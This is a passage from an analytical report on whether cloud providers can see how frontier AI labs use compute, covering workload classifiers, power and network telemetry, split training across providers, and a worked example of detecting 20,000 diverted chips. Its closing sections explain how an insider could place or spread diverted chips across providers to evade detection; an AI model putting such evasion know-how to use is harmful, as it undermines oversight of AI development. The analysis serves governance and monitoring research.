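The crudest approach is to look at what the customer ordered. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network made it much more likely that the customer was planning large-scale training. Such orders help a provider pick out a would-be frontier developer from thousands of ordinary customers. They are less helpful when the customer is OpenAI, which routinely orders machines on that scale and also uses them for inference.

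A finer approach is to distinguish training from inference by how the chips behave. A big training run keeps a very large number of chips busy at a fairly constant level for weeks. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. Inference load rises and falls with user demand. The difference matters commercially to providers because it affects how many machines they can put on one power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements in cloud data centers which found that training machines hit their power peaks together, leaving only about 3% of headroom for adding machines, compared with about 21% for inference.

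Workload classification has reached 95% accuracy on data from the MIT SuperCloud, a university computing cluster, and Heim and colleagues cite this result as evidence that classification works. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data as 3,430 labelled jobs, all of which trained neural networks. The task was to tell apart 26 types of network, most of them small image-recognition models, using readings such as chip temperature, memory use and power draw. The labelled data contained no inference, so the result does not show whether a classifier can separate training from inference.

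Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reached the 95% in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by summarizing each chip's readings over the whole job instead of taking a single slice. Their test may also have been easier than it sounds. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, and the researchers appear to have split the recordings, not the jobs, between training and testing. If so, some test recordings could have come from jobs whose other chips were in the training data.

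The SuperCloud's accelerator section was also very different from a frontier cluster, with only 448 older Nvidia chips across 224 machines. The researchers ran the labelled jobs themselves using common, published models, so the jobs were more uniform than a lab's own work would be. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a 5% error rate may be far too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also warn that the signs of training change as algorithms and chips do, so a classifier would need regular updating.

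In a newer test, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. During each recording, the chip was training or running one of 17 open language models, or doing one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It recognized training mainly by the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's weights at the end of each step. The power signal briefly goes quiet during this update, probably because the speed of the chip's memory limits it. Inference has no such step. The experiment covered only one chip, and the largest model had 21 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

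The best evidence from a working cloud concerns network traffic. *LLMPrism*, by Jiang, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud (2025), describes a system for a provider in the usual position of knowing which machines each customer has rented, but not how many jobs the customer is running on them or which machines belong to which job. The system uses only the logs of the network switches, which record how much data each chip sent to each other chip, and when.

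The method relies on the fixed communication patterns of training jobs. Chips exchange data only with other chips in the same job, so the system sorts them into groups by linking every pair that communicates. The switches can't detect data exchanged inside a single server, so the system also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. It then works out how the customer has divided the job. Chips that hold successive layers of the model send packets of a constant size, whereas chips that hold copies of the same model exchange bursts of varying size at the end of each training step. The system can also use those bursts to tell one step from the next.

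Jiang and colleagues report that their system identified every training job, and how its customer had divided it, from one minute of traffic, and that the reconstructed timelines were off by less than 0.3%. The system looks for faults that slow customers' jobs, and has been running since October 2024 on a platform that serves hundreds of Huawei's internal users and partner organizations. Because the platform is for training, the system never had to distinguish training from inference. Still, a provider with such a tool could count a customer's training jobs and list the chips in each one, which is much more than a monthly bill contains.

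It is less clear how much this would reveal about a frontier lab. Labs train models of every size all the time, and most of their experiments never become products. A provider that correctly identified a 5,000-chip training run at OpenAI would not know from that alone whether the run was an experiment or part of a planned product.

### How the rental arrangement changes the view

All of this assumes that one company owns the machines, runs them and bills the lab. Many contracts don't work that way.

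A landlord that leases out a whole building and leaves the tenant to install the machines may have no access to the network or the chips, but it does have an electricity meter. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied what such a meter could detect. About once a second, training alternates between heavy computing and exchanging results between chips, and the building's power draw rises and falls with it. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links clog, so the researchers tracked it with a method from passive sonar. Using five minutes of readings, taken at least twice a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

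The method was tested only on simulated data, in which one job used 90% of the power that went to AI work. A building with ten jobs of equal size might be much harder to read. A landlord that checked every five minutes would also get about three false alarms a day. Monitoring is simpler in a building leased to a single tenant, because one customer uses all the power. In a shared data center, the provider has to meter each row of machines to know whose consumption it is measuring.

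Bare-metal rental gives the customer the whole machine without a hypervisor, the layer of provider software that normally runs underneath a customer's programs. That removes the provider's easiest way to read the chip counters. The provider still has its billing records and can measure power draw and the traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues consider these measurements useful even without any access to the machine's software.

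A provider that designed the chips can probably observe more. Reading an accelerator's counters can require a tool from the chip's vendor, and when Anthropic rents Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, the vendor and the provider are the same company. Google and Amazon also know their own chips' power curves and peak speeds better than any outsider, which should make their estimates of compute use more accurate. But being able to measure this doesn't mean that they keep a tally for each customer.

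Subcontracting divides the information about a customer's work between two companies. When CoreWeave supplies machines that Google resells to OpenAI, CoreWeave has the meters and switches, but its contract is with Google. Google has the contract with OpenAI but may have only the telemetry that CoreWeave passes on. The same applies to the Oracle machines that OpenAI used through Azure. Even a lab's only contractual supplier can therefore lack some of the measurements.

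Confidential computing further restricts what the provider can see of the fifth layer. It runs the customer's code and processes its data inside a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep both secret even from the company that owns the machine. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do recent server processors from AMD and Intel. The customer then relies less on the provider's promise not to look, because the hardware makes looking much harder. The provider still knows how many chips it has rented out and how much electricity they draw.

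The same technology could also let a provider learn more than it does today. The protected area can issue a signed statement about what ran inside it. A lab could use this to prove to its provider or a regulator that it ran a particular safety test, or didn't train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues describe this as promising but not yet proven in production. It also depends on the lab's cooperation, so it would be most useful to a lab that wanted outsiders to check its work.

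### What Microsoft knew about Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military, in a rare public case of a large cloud company investigating what a major customer was doing. The case shows which of the five layers a provider uses when it has a reason to investigate, although the customer wasn't an AI lab and the dispute was mostly about stored data.

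Microsoft twice reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and reached different conclusions. According to CBS News, the first review followed a *Guardian* report that the military's use of Azure and Microsoft's AI services had surged during the war in Gaza. An outside reviewer took part. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had "found no evidence to date" that its technology had been "used to target or harm people", as quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*.

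On August 6, the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands (Berger, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, 2025). According to Reason's *Israel Used Microsoft To Build a Massive Domestic Eavesdropping System* (2025), Microsoft confirmed that the unit was a customer but said it had "no information" about the data on its servers.

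Microsoft announced a second review on August 15, this time explicitly because of the press report. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services. He wrote that reviewers had never opened the customer's content and had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The evidence he mentioned concerned how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

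That is more or less billing data, and Microsoft must have had much of it all along, because a company that charges for storage knows how many terabytes it is storing and in which country. But Microsoft had no reason to think the terabytes were phone calls. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the *Guardian* for reporting based partly on sources who "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Once Microsoft knew what to look for, it confirmed parts of the story from its own files in about six weeks.

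A skeptic could say that Microsoft knew more than it admitted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* notes the *Guardian*'s report that the project grew out of a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's then commander. Whether or not Microsoft's managers knew what the service was for, the case makes providers look like unreliable monitors. If they knew, the first review missed or passed over information that people in the company could have provided. Otherwise, managers had learned very little about the service's purpose in years of providing it.

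The customer seems to have kept its data. Ynet reports that the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data center in a hurry after the August article. According to Berger, Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed everything up before the cut-off and that the cut-off had not harmed their operations. Sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to questions about this, so the destination is unconfirmed.

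An AI lab would find it harder to leave. Copying a few thousand terabytes takes days or weeks, while a lab that lost its only provider would have to find hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are in short supply. A sole provider of compute therefore has much more leverage than Microsoft had here, but no better idea of what its customer is doing.

### How complete the view ever was

While Microsoft was OpenAI's only provider, it must have known OpenAI's capacity almost exactly. It could also have estimated OpenAI's actual use quite well if its engineers collected chip-level data or calibrated their power readings. Microsoft may never have made that estimate, since a provider can bill a customer and identify failing machines without totaling the customer's operations.

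Microsoft also had information about OpenAI that usage metering doesn't capture. It helped build OpenAI's supercomputers and had to get the machines ready, so it would have heard about a large training run in advance. Such information was probably the most useful Microsoft had about OpenAI's work, but it came from OpenAI's managers, so it is of limited use against an insider who is one of them.

Premise 1 therefore holds for quantities. A sole provider could establish a firm upper bound on a lab's total compute and, with some effort, estimate the total. It could probably also distinguish large training runs from inference, although the tests so far cover only single chips, simulations and a platform built only for training. It could not tell an approved training run from an unapproved one, which is the distinction that matters if the worry is about insiders. Microsoft's records never contained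 information about which runs were approved, so OpenAI's move to many providers did not deprive Microsoft of it.

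## Which work runs where, and whether one training run can span providers

Premise 3 is that each provider sees only its own part of a lab's compute. How much that hides depends on how the lab divides its work. A lab can give whole tasks to different providers, for instance by training a model on Amazon's machines and answering users on SpaceX's. It can also split one task between providers, in which case Amazon and Google might each run half of a training job.

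If a lab places a training run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations entirely with one provider, that provider can estimate the run's full size by compute accounting, but the lab's other providers see none of it. If the lab instead splits the run evenly among three providers, none of them can see its full size. Each counts 2 × 10²⁶ operations and may mistake its share for a complete, smaller run.

### Where Anthropic's work runs

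Anthropic's training is best documented at Amazon. Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner in November 2024, and Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* reports that the deal committed Anthropic to Trainium chips for its largest models. In April 2026, Anthropic said more loosely that its new capacity at Amazon was "to train and run Claude", and the same agreement adds inference in Asia and Europe. So Amazon hosts both training and inference, and being the primary training partner doesn't mean that it hosts all the training.

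Google's role is less clear. When Anthropic expanded its use of TPUs in October 2025, it said the chips would help it serve growing customer demand and would also power testing, deployment and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended). It didn't mention training runs. Six months later, Anthropic wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and matches workloads to the chips that suit them best. That description would fit if all three did some pre-training, or if Trainium did all of it and the TPUs were used only to refine and serve the models afterwards.

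The same April announcement mentions Azure only as a place where customers can get Claude. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company offers a lab's model through its own API, the lab may not control the machines that run it and may be unable to switch them to research. Still, a minimum payment of $44.9 billion seems like a lot for a sales channel, so Anthropic may well run other work on Azure too.

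The evidence is clearest for Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's deal with SpaceX was meant to raise usage limits for paying subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic raised those limits when it announced the deal, and Upstox quotes Tom Brown as saying that Claude inference on Colossus would ramp up "in the next few days".

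The hardware would allow other uses. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) advertises the site's 220,000 Nvidia chips for training and fine-tuning as well as inference. But the chips come from several generations, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that this mix made the site a poor place to train SpaceX's own model, Grok. A training run moves at the pace of its slowest chips, while chips serving separate users don't have to wait for one another. Anthropic also rents capacity at Colossus 2, where the chips are uniform and training would be easier, but it is unclear what Anthropic runs there.

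All this is more informative about serving customers than about research, which is the larger part of the work. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Anthropic has therefore described only vaguely where most of its computing happens. The location can also change, since Anthropic has its own software for assigning jobs to chips and clouds, so a provider that hosts a training run one month may host mostly inference the next.

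### Where OpenAI's work runs

OpenAI has disclosed more about how much capacity it will use than about where it will be. According to *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* (Belkhit, 2026), OpenAI committed to 3 gigawatts of inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems alongside its February 2026 funding round. The training portion is slightly larger than all the capacity OpenAI rented at the end of 2025. The new machines will add to existing systems at Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle, but the announced split doesn't assign the training capacity to any one of them. That assignment is the most important detail for premise 3, because a single company with all 2 gigawatts could watch every large run on that capacity, whereas three companies with a third each might host different runs or pieces of the same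 one.

AWS seems to do more inference than training for OpenAI. Belkhit describes AWS's earlier work with OpenAI as mainly hosting models. The February agreement made AWS the only outside cloud for OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents. OpenAI's 2 gigawatts of Trainium are in addition to the Nvidia capacity, and it could use them for training or inference.

The public record on training sites is older. OpenAI was still pre-training on Microsoft's supercomputers in June 2024, and it credited Microsoft's machines again when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In July 2025 it said it had begun early training and inference work on Oracle's machines in Abilene, Texas. So at least two providers have hosted some of its training, but OpenAI hasn't made clear what share each has hosted.

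| Lab and provider | What the companies state | What others report | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Amazon | Primary training partner; also inference | Trainium for the largest models (Data Center Frontier) | Whether all pre-training happens there |
| Anthropic at Google | Customer demand, testing, alignment research | Nothing more specific | Whether TPUs do any pre-training |
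| Anthropic at Microsoft | Claude available to Azure customers | Minimum payments of $44.9 billion (Sean) | What else runs there |
| Anthropic at SpaceX | Inference on Colossus 1 | Chip mix unsuited to training Grok (Tom's Hardware) | Use of Colossus 2 |
| OpenAI at Microsoft | Pre-training, up to early 2025 | Part of the base for the 2026 expansion (Belkhit) | Share of training now |
| OpenAI at Oracle | Early training and inference, July 2025 | Part of the base for the 2026 expansion (Belkhit) | Share of training now |
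| OpenAI at AWS | Platform for business agents; Trainium capacity | Earlier work mainly model hosting (Belkhit) | Whether any large runs happen there |

### Why a training run normally stays in one place

Large models normally train in one data center because the chips have to share results at every step, as Reddy (2026) explains in *A Link Budget for Learning*. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different examples. At the end of a step, each group has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how much to change that weight and in which direction. The groups average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. In the standard method, the next step can't start until all the groups have finished.

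Frontier labs don't usually publish the size of their models. Amazon has published the size of Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download. It has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. At 16 bits per number, one gradient for a model of that size comes to:

1.1 × 10¹² weights × 16 bits ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ bits, or about 2.2 terabytes

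Two sites that shared a run would each have to send the other this much at every step. Reddy simulated a fiber link 1,000 kilometers long and found that a single wavelength of light could carry 52 billion such numbers per second:

1.1 × 10¹² numbers ÷ 5.2 × 10¹⁰ numbers per second ≈ 21 seconds

If a step takes ten seconds of computing, which is a reasonable assumption, the chips would spend two-thirds of their time waiting. With 21 wavelengths, the wait drops to one second. One fiber can carry dozens of wavelengths, so a company with its own long-distance fiber could use that many. The chips, which are very expensive, would still be idle about a tenth of the time.

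Traffic inside each site is even heavier. A model this large doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that hold its pieces pass intermediate results back and forth many times in each training step. Over a long link, the delays from these exchanges would add up, so each site in a shared run normally keeps a complete copy of the model.

SpaceX had trouble at a much shorter distance. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays linking Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away. Light covers ten miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the site's aging network equipment was probably more to blame than the distance. Upstox reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave a simpler reason for renting out Colossus 1: the company had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

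### One run in several data centers

Companies with better networks have trained across sites for years. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on chips in several data centers, using the standard method, in which the sites exchange data at every step. OpenAI said it had pre-trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once. In November 2025, Microsoft announced it had connected its new Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta over a dedicated fiber network so they could work on the same training job. Anthropic describes Project Rainier as one cluster spread over multiple US data centers.

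In all of these examples, each training run stays with one provider. Google owned every site it used for Gemini, GPT-4.5 ran on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Project Rainier is Amazon's. Microsoft could measure a training run spread across two states as completely as one in a single data hall, and would only need to combine its own records.

The standard training method would be much harder to use across rival providers. Amazon and Google, for example, would need a very fast link between their clusters, and the chips on one side would sit idle whenever the other side had a fault.

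### Training with less communication

DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a training method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, removes most of the need for such a link. Each site starts from the same copy of the model, trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H, and then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and begin again from the new copy (*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, 2025).

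If the sites exchange once every H steps, traffic falls by about a factor of H. With H at 100, the trillion-weight model above would need its 21-second exchange on one wavelength every 1,000 seconds of computing instead of every ten. Reddy found that the sites could also round each number to 5 bits with little harm, which would shorten the exchange to about seven seconds. Reddy tested this on a toy model with 22,000 weights, so it may not hold for much larger models.

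DiLoCo has a price, because sites that train alone drift apart, and an average of their changes is not the same as the result of training together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the method's central limitation, although it also cites work in which DiLoCo matched or beat the standard method for the same amount of compute. By late 2025, researchers had used DiLoCo and its variants on models of up to 10 billion weights, with as much as 500 times less communication, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*

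Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links between data centers can provide. In this version, the sites don't wait for one another, so a site can fail and rejoin later. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with the standard method. In simulations with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the standard method.

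Ergo has about 90 times as many total weights as that 12-billion-weight model. The total is the relevant count because the sites have to exchange changes to every weight, even though Ergo uses only about 55 billion for any one piece of text. The published test most relevant to the big clouds was therefore far below frontier scale, though 12 billion is not a technical limit and somebody may have trained a larger model this way. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) presents the method as research into using idle machines across Google's own network.

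A lab that rents irregular amounts of capacity from eight companies has a similar reason to be interested, but it would face two problems that Google didn't. Douillard reports mixing two generations of Google's TPUs in one run without loss of quality, but Trainium chips and TPUs come from different companies, run different software and round numbers differently. Each provider would also hold a complete copy of an unreleased model, so there would be more copies to protect from theft. A lab that can get enough chips from one provider has little reason to accept either problem.

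### How reinforcement learning loosens the constraint

The argument for a single site is strongest for pre-training and weaker for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts problems such as programming tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models learn much of their skill this way.

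Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take more compute than the adjustments do. The machines that produce them don't need to communicate with one another. They need a fresh copy of the weights now and then, and they send back text. For a model with 1.1 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, the copy takes about a minute and a half over a link of 100 gigabits per second:

1.1 × 10¹² weights × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 88 seconds

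The text is tiny by comparison, since a hundred million word fragments fit in less than a gigabyte. While a new copy of the model is being sent, the machines can keep working with the old one, because the method tolerates attempts from a slightly outdated model.

A lab could therefore adjust the weights on one provider's cluster and generate the attempts on several others, even if they use different kinds of chips. Prime Intellect, a start-up, did this publicly in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors around the world generated the attempts on their own machines while a central cluster trained the model. INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, so it is not evidence that pre-training can be spread out as easily.

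A provider that hosted only the attempts would be handling part of a training run but would see little sign of it. The classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp built recognizes training mainly by the moment when a chip updates its weights, and these chips never do that. The work would look like inference, though it might seem a little strange because the load wouldn't rise and fall with customer demand and terabytes of new weights would keep arriving from outside.

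It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic spreads reinforcement learning over several providers. Anthropic could probably do so easily, because it already runs Claude on all the chips involved and has software to send work to each cloud.

### Which division the deals produce

The 2025 and 2026 deals mostly divide the labs' work by task. The companies describe capacity by purpose. Anthropic puts inference on Colossus 1, for example, and OpenAI orders training and inference capacity separately. Anthropic also matches workloads to chips, which assumes that a workload stays on one kind of chip. There is no public evidence of a frontier pre-training run that spanned two cloud companies. Providers also offer enough capacity in one place to make such a run unnecessary. Amazon's Project Rainier cluster in Indiana had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips when it started up in late 2025, according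 to Data Center Frontier.

Premise 3 is therefore true of totals but weaker than it sounds, because whichever provider hosts a large pre-training run can probably measure all of it, and that run may be the lab's biggest job of the year. The same provider may know almost nothing about the lab's inference elsewhere. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training most likely to be spread across providers. As labs use more of their training compute for it, the share of a model's training that any one provider can measure will probably shrink, even if no lab ever splits a pre-training run.

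## What "overall compute use" means, and what a partial view reveals

A provider's ignorance of a lab's total compute use matters only if the total would reveal something worth knowing. According to Premise 5, the total is what would reveal misuse by insiders. But "overall use" can mean at least four things, and an insider who quietly takes over some of a lab's chips may leave three of them unchanged.

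### Four meanings of overall use

Contracted capacity is all the compute a lab has arranged to use, now or later. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Running capacity is the part that is installed and switched on. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts running at the end of 2025. That is a seventh of the capacity covered by its April 2026 agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom, as counted in Askayo's *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A list of long-term contracts can also leave out machines rented under short-term ones. Rijo reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute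 spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. If the two figures count the same spending, about half of it went to short-term compute. The short-term share of the chips would be smaller, since Anthropic told investors that short-term compute costs significantly more.

Operations used are the calculations that the chips actually carried out. This number can change while the chips and the bill stay the same. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%. A lab that moved 100,000 chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning would therefore appear to use less compute by this measure, even if the chips were never idle.

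The division of use is how a lab splits its compute among research, training runs, customers, and its own staff's use of its models. A lab could use the same total two years in a row but split it quite differently.

It is also unclear whether a lab's compute includes the machines that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. Epoch AI counts them for Anthropic, which pays for this compute, and estimates that they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. It leaves them out for OpenAI, which did not pay for the machines Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Those machines may have amounted to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Two analysts with complete records could therefore report totals for OpenAI that differed by as much as 25%, solely because one counted these machines and the other did not.

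### How labs divide their compute

The most detailed estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), nearly three-quarters of the total. The figures for the last quarter of the year were projections.

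Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which directly produced released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. It estimated that all final runs together cost about $500 million. Denain and Wu later made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably made up a larger share of operations.

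A lab's largest training run can shrink while its total compute use grows. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall because OpenAI was spending much more on experiments.

| Lab and period | R&D | Serving customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% | Investor documents seen by the press (Epoch AI) |
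| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Reported figures (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% | Projections from December 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than two-thirds | Less than a third | Prospectus (Downing) |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and fits a projected R&D bill of about $9 billion out of roughly $16 billion. For Anthropic, Epoch AI counted $4.1 billion of reported training costs as R&D and estimated inference spending from the company's gross margin. A 40% margin on revenue of $4.5 billion leaves $2.7 billion of costs, which Epoch AI treated as inference compute. That makes inference about 40% of the $6.8 billion total, which is perhaps a little high because some of the $2.7 billion may have gone on other things, such as customer support.

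None of these estimates separates out use by the lab's own staff, which would include an insider using an unreleased model to break into other companies' computers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, gives some of the few published figures on internal use. It projects that in 2027 the leading lab will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI systems that do its research, another 35% for those systems' experiments, and 20% to generate training data.

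Even a well-placed observer can misjudge how a lab divides its compute. Willison (2024) quoted a July 2024 press report whose source knew about a cluster OpenAI rented from Microsoft. The cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and about 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT. The report put OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion, more than twice the $1.8 billion in the investor documents. A likely explanation is that OpenAI did much of its research on other machines. The cluster was equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024. Microsoft owned nearly all of that fleet, so the source could have had a partial view even though OpenAI relied almost entirely on one provider.

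### An invented lab with four providers

A hypothetical lab shows what a provider can learn from its own share of the chips. The lab rents one million H100-class chips, slightly fewer than the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Providers A, B, C and D supply 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of them. The largest share is also realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses supplied Anthropic with the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, or roughly half of its fleet.

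Each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. That percentage is slightly above the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, but their range is for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Together, the lab's chips perform 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second.

| Provider | Chips | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations on all of them | 20,000 chips as a share |
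|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 72 days | 5% |
| B | 300,000 | 96 days | 6.7% |
| C | 200,000 | 145 days | 10% |
| D | 100,000 | 289 days | 20% |
| All four | 1,000,000 | 29 days | 2% |

Provider A supplies the lab with 400,000 chips, so it knows the lab has at least that many in total. Provider D supplies 100,000, so it knows only that the total is at least 100,000. Neither can set an upper limit, because a provider's own records don't show how many other suppliers the lab has, if any.

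A provider could narrow down the total if it knew how many suppliers there were and where it ranked. If A knew it was the largest of four, none of the others could have more than 400,000 chips, so the total would be between 400,000 and 1.6 million. If D knew it was the smallest of four, the total would be at least 400,000, but there would still be no maximum. The number of suppliers is often public. A provider's rank is harder to find out, and a title such as "primary" partner is a poor guide to it.

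### Looking for a large training run

Is the lab carrying out a training run of 10²⁷ operations? At the speed assumed here, Epoch AI's estimates of GPT-4.5's chips and duration imply 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so this run would be roughly two to eight times as large. With 200,000 chips it would take almost five months:

10²⁷ operations ÷ (200,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days

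A or B could host the run and have chips to spare. C would need every chip it rents to the lab, and D doesn't have enough. After 30 days, the host would have counted about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would not yet know how large the run was going to be, although the lab might have told it how long it needed the chips.

If A found no large training job on its own machines, B might still be hosting one. The lab's total compute wouldn't show whether there was one either. In 145 days, all the chips together perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for five runs of this size or for thousands of small experiments. The provider that hosted the run would know more about it than someone who knew only the exact total.

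### Looking for 20,000 diverted chips

The question closest to the worry about insiders is whether someone is using 20,000 of the chips for a purpose the lab has not approved. In 30 days they perform:

20,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a lot of computing for one person or a small group. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024, took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

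Yet 20,000 chips are only 2% of the lab's total. If one company supplied all one million chips, it would have to notice a 2% change, and its measurements might not be accurate enough. If it assumed the chips ran at 38% of peak speed when the true figure was 40%, it would underestimate the lab's compute use by 5%.

With four providers, the same 20,000 chips are 5% of A's part and 20% of D's. A diversion placed with one provider is always a larger share of that provider's view than of the whole:

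share of the provider's part = share of the whole ÷ provider's fraction of the whole

At A, the diversion is 2% ÷ 0.4 = 5%. It would stand out more at a smaller provider, so an insider who thought about this would choose A.

An insider could also spread the work, taking 8,000 chips at A, 6,000 at B, 4,000 at C and 2,000 at D. The diversion would then be 2% of the lab's chips at each provider, the same share as with a sole provider. No arrangement gets it below 2% at all four, because the overall share is the average of the four providers' shares, weighted by size, and they can't all be below their average. Chips spread this way would suit running many copies of a finished model but would be awkward for pre-training.

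A larger share is easier to notice only if the provider's load is otherwise fairly steady. Suppose the load at each provider typically varies by 5% from day to day, independently of the others. Some of the ups and downs cancel out in the total, which varies by:

√(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) × 5% ≈ 2.7%

The diversion is smaller than this ordinary variation in the total, but it is as large as the ordinary variation at A and four times as large as the ordinary variation at D. The total is steadier than any of its parts, but not steady enough to offset the diversion's smaller share of it.

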